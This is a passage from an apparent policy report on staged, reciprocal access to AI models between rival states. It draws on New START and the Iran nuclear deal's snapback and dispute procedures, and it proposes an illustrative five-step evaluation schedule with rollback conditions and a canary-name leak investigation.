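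Three changes to the rules would have made Russia's moves harder to disguise, though they probably would not have prevented them. A pause clause should name the site or model concerned and expire within weeks. A side that refuses to attend a dispute meeting should automatically have its access suspended. The treaty's expiry also shows that an agreement can end because one government does not answer a letter, so a schedule that would lapse without renewal should extend automatically by a month or two, during which both sides keep their existing access but gain no more.

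### Iran's five steps and the return of sanctions

Under the Iran deal, which took effect on 18 October 2015, Iran had to remove the core vessel of its Arak reactor and fill the openings with concrete before it received the first sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018, even though inspectors had verified Iran's compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. The United States could restore its sanctions, but Iran could not reuse the old reactor core. Like Iran, a host that has opened a model cannot undo that step if the rival withdraws.

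Iran did not respond at once. *Fact Sheet on Iran’s Reduction of Some JCPOA Commitments*, an Iranian government statement reproduced by Iran Watch, mentions a warning letter from the president in June 2018 and 16 from the foreign minister. Arms Control Association's *Iran Abandons Uranium Limits* reports that in May 2019 Iran announced it would reduce its compliance every 60 days until it got the relief it wanted. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, and the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, give dates for the earlier steps.

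| Date | Limit that Iran stopped observing | Could Iran go back? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | Yes, by exporting or diluting the excess |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | Yes, by stopping and diluting the product |
| September 2019 | Centrifuge research | Only partly: it could dismantle machines but not unlearn results |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | Yes, by stopping |
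| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | Yes, by removing machines |

Iran's foreign minister called all five steps reversible, in a message that USIP, an institute funded by the American government, reproduced. The assessment in the last column is less generous. The method still had advantages. Each announcement gave the other governments about two months to respond, and Iran said it would keep cooperating fully with inspectors after the fifth step. But the steps did not bring the sanctions relief Iran demanded, and Iran had by then abandoned the deal's main limits.

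The other governments had a stronger option, known as snapback. Normally, Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Security Council had 30 days after a complaint of serious non-performance to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically, so no country could block them with a veto.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. In a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they cited what they called Iran's "persistent and significant non-performance". A resolution to keep the sanctions relief got four votes in favour, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

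Snapback worked as designed and restored the UN sanctions, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reported that by then Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and that American officials were unsure where all of it was. Iran responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend its latest arrangement with the inspectors. The response was predictable, because Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, and the Security Council recorded this warning in the resolution that created snapback.

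The power to use snapback was due to end on 18 October 2025, which made matters worse. Without an extension, the three European governments had to use their strongest threat within weeks or lose it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

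The reversed vote is worth copying for AI because it prevents a side accused of cheating from keeping its access by blocking a decision. But snapback applied only to Iran, which had no equivalent tool when the United States left the deal. Under a reciprocal schedule, either side should be able to use snapback. It should also withdraw access one step at a time, so that a government does not have to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing all access.

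### What a host can take back

A host that withdraws access stops only new learning. When Washington stopped sending missile data, Moscow's knowledge slowly went out of date. Iran's centrifuge research is a closer parallel to opening a model, because no later decision could remove what its engineers had learned.

Access to a model should therefore stop without notice, and the notice period should apply to everything else: incident warnings, dispute meetings and the duty to protect what the visitor has already taken. Three months' notice is safe for missiles because inspectors can't use their last visits to acquire them, but evaluators could spend those months collecting as many answers from the model as possible. Both nuclear agreements offer a precedent for continuing some cooperation. Russia and the United States kept exchanging launch warnings after the suspension, and the Security Council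 wrote its resolution so that work to make the Arak reactor safer could continue after snapback.

Honest mistakes are almost certain to cause alarms. Suppose each step involves 20 checks, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a breach. Over six steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If the first alarm ended the exchange, two honest states would fail to finish 70 per cent of the time. They could instead repeat each failed check and act only if it failed again. If the errors were independent, the chance of acting on a false alarm over the whole schedule would fall to about 1.2 per cent. But a check that catches 80 per cent of real breaches would then confirm only 64 per cent of them. Repeating the check also would not help if the test itself were faulty.

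Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence. The examining side can ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some of its AI computing during the investigation, which would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties to deter a state from committing a series of small breaches that are each too ambiguous to punish.

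A dispute procedure has to keep moving even if one side wants to delay it. Under the Iran deal, a joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, and ministers had another 15. A board of three, with one member from each side and one independent, could give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers or instead of them. The commission then had five more days before the complaint could go to the Security Council, which had 30 days to decide. The whole process took 65 days, which was quick for a nuclear dispute, unless the parties agreed to extend a stage.

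### Models change faster than the steps

METR, the non-profit evaluator, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the pace holds, it grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m / 3.6).

A six-month step spans about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly a threefold rise. METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or about three working days. By the end of such a step it would be about 86 hours, or about two working weeks. A schedule with five six-month steps would span more than eight doublings, so the model that the visitor examined at the start would be largely obsolete by the end.

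The nuclear procedures would be slow for AI. By the same formula, the horizon would grow by half during a 65-day dispute like Iran's and by almost 80 per cent during New START's three months' notice. These figures are a rough guide to risk, because METR mostly tests models on software tasks and a model that can work three times as long isn't necessarily three times as dangerous. Still, they suggest that each step should last weeks rather than half a year.

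Trust in a rival's conduct can carry over from one model to the next, but confidence in a model can't. If B's evaluators kept to their question cap last spring, this is some evidence that they will do so again, at least under the same leadership. A finding that A's old model could not help with a biological weapon says little about A's new one. A stronger model is also a bigger prize. In the earlier invented example, state A gained 2 from an honest exchange and lost 8 if B cheated, so it needed 80 per cent confidence in B. If a new model tripled the possible loss but not the gain, A would need

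24 / (2 + 24) ≈ 92 per cent.

A record that justified opening the old model might not be good enough to justify opening a new one. The new model should therefore start near the beginning of the schedule, although a side with a clean record could move through the early steps faster.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is original to this report, and no government has proposed it. Each step takes about six weeks, with 20 working days for testing and two weeks for reports. The "older model" is one the host released at least six months earlier. Both sides grant each other the same access, in sessions that start and end at the same time.

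| Access | Matching duty | Check | Condition for advance | Condition for rollback | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both teams test the same public model | Exchange scores and methods | Each team reruns part of the other's test | The teams explain any large difference in scores | A missed deadline restarts the step | Each side has shown how it tests |
| 2. 30,000 questions to a released model, filters on | Same cap and same days | Signed log; comparison with the public product | Both reports delivered; no unexplained gaps in the log | Exceeding the cap, or altering answers | The visitor keeps the answers |
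| 3. 30,000 questions to an older model, safeguards off, at the host's site | Same cap; only scores and 1,000 random answers may leave | Hash of the model; search of the visitors on leaving | Each side reports the dangerous weaknesses it found | Other answers leave the site | Knowledge of what the model can do without safeguards |
| 4. Fine-tuning of the same older model on the host's machines | Same number of training runs | Model learns a harmless invented fact | Both sides agree on what the tuned model can do | Unapproved training code, or a copied model | Knowledge of what data removes the safeguards |
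| 5. Sealed test of an unreleased model, score only | One unreleased model each | Secure enclave on hardware that both have inspected | None: the two sides renew the step for each new model | The model in service does not match the one tested | Knowledge of how far the host has got |

The sequence takes about seven months, or nearly two doublings. It gives visitors deeper access to older models than to new ones, so the host never gives its deepest access to the model it values most. It leaves out activations because visitors can't yet learn enough from them to justify the host's risk, and weights because nobody can recall a copy. When either side puts a much stronger model into use, that model enters at step 2. Step 5 is the last step, but the prospect of seeing the next model still gives both sides a reason to behave.

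Suppose that during step 3, A's model used 200 invented names for people and places in its examples. The names came from a sealed list whose hash B had received beforehand, and all 200 appeared in answers that should never have left A's site. Two months later, a company in B releases a new model. A asks it 200 questions designed to draw out the names, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a match by luck, and A finds five matches. The chance of five or more is about two in a million, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

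However, the matches do not show who was responsible. B's evaluators may have smuggled the answers out, but a thief or an employee could also have taken them from A's own computers. A could even have put the names online for B's companies to collect.

A sends B its evidence, and all sessions in both countries stop that day. Incident warnings continue. B has ten days to explain, for instance by producing a public web page that contains the names. If it can't, a panel has 20 days to investigate, with one member from each side and one independent. The panel examines A's access records. An approved program searches the company's training data and reports only whether the names are there and where they came from. The time horizon would still grow by about a fifth during a 30-day dispute.

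If the panel finds an innocent source or a leak on A's side, the sessions resume and B gets back the days it lost. If it finds that the company obtained the answers from B's evaluators, both sides return to step 2 until the next generation of models, and B must replace its team. If B refuses to admit the panel, steps 3 to 5 end for both. If A refuses to open its own records, it loses its access in the same way.

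In every case, the company's model keeps what it has learned. A's main protection is the cap it set before B's team arrived, which limits its loss to 30,000 answers from a model that was already at least six months old.
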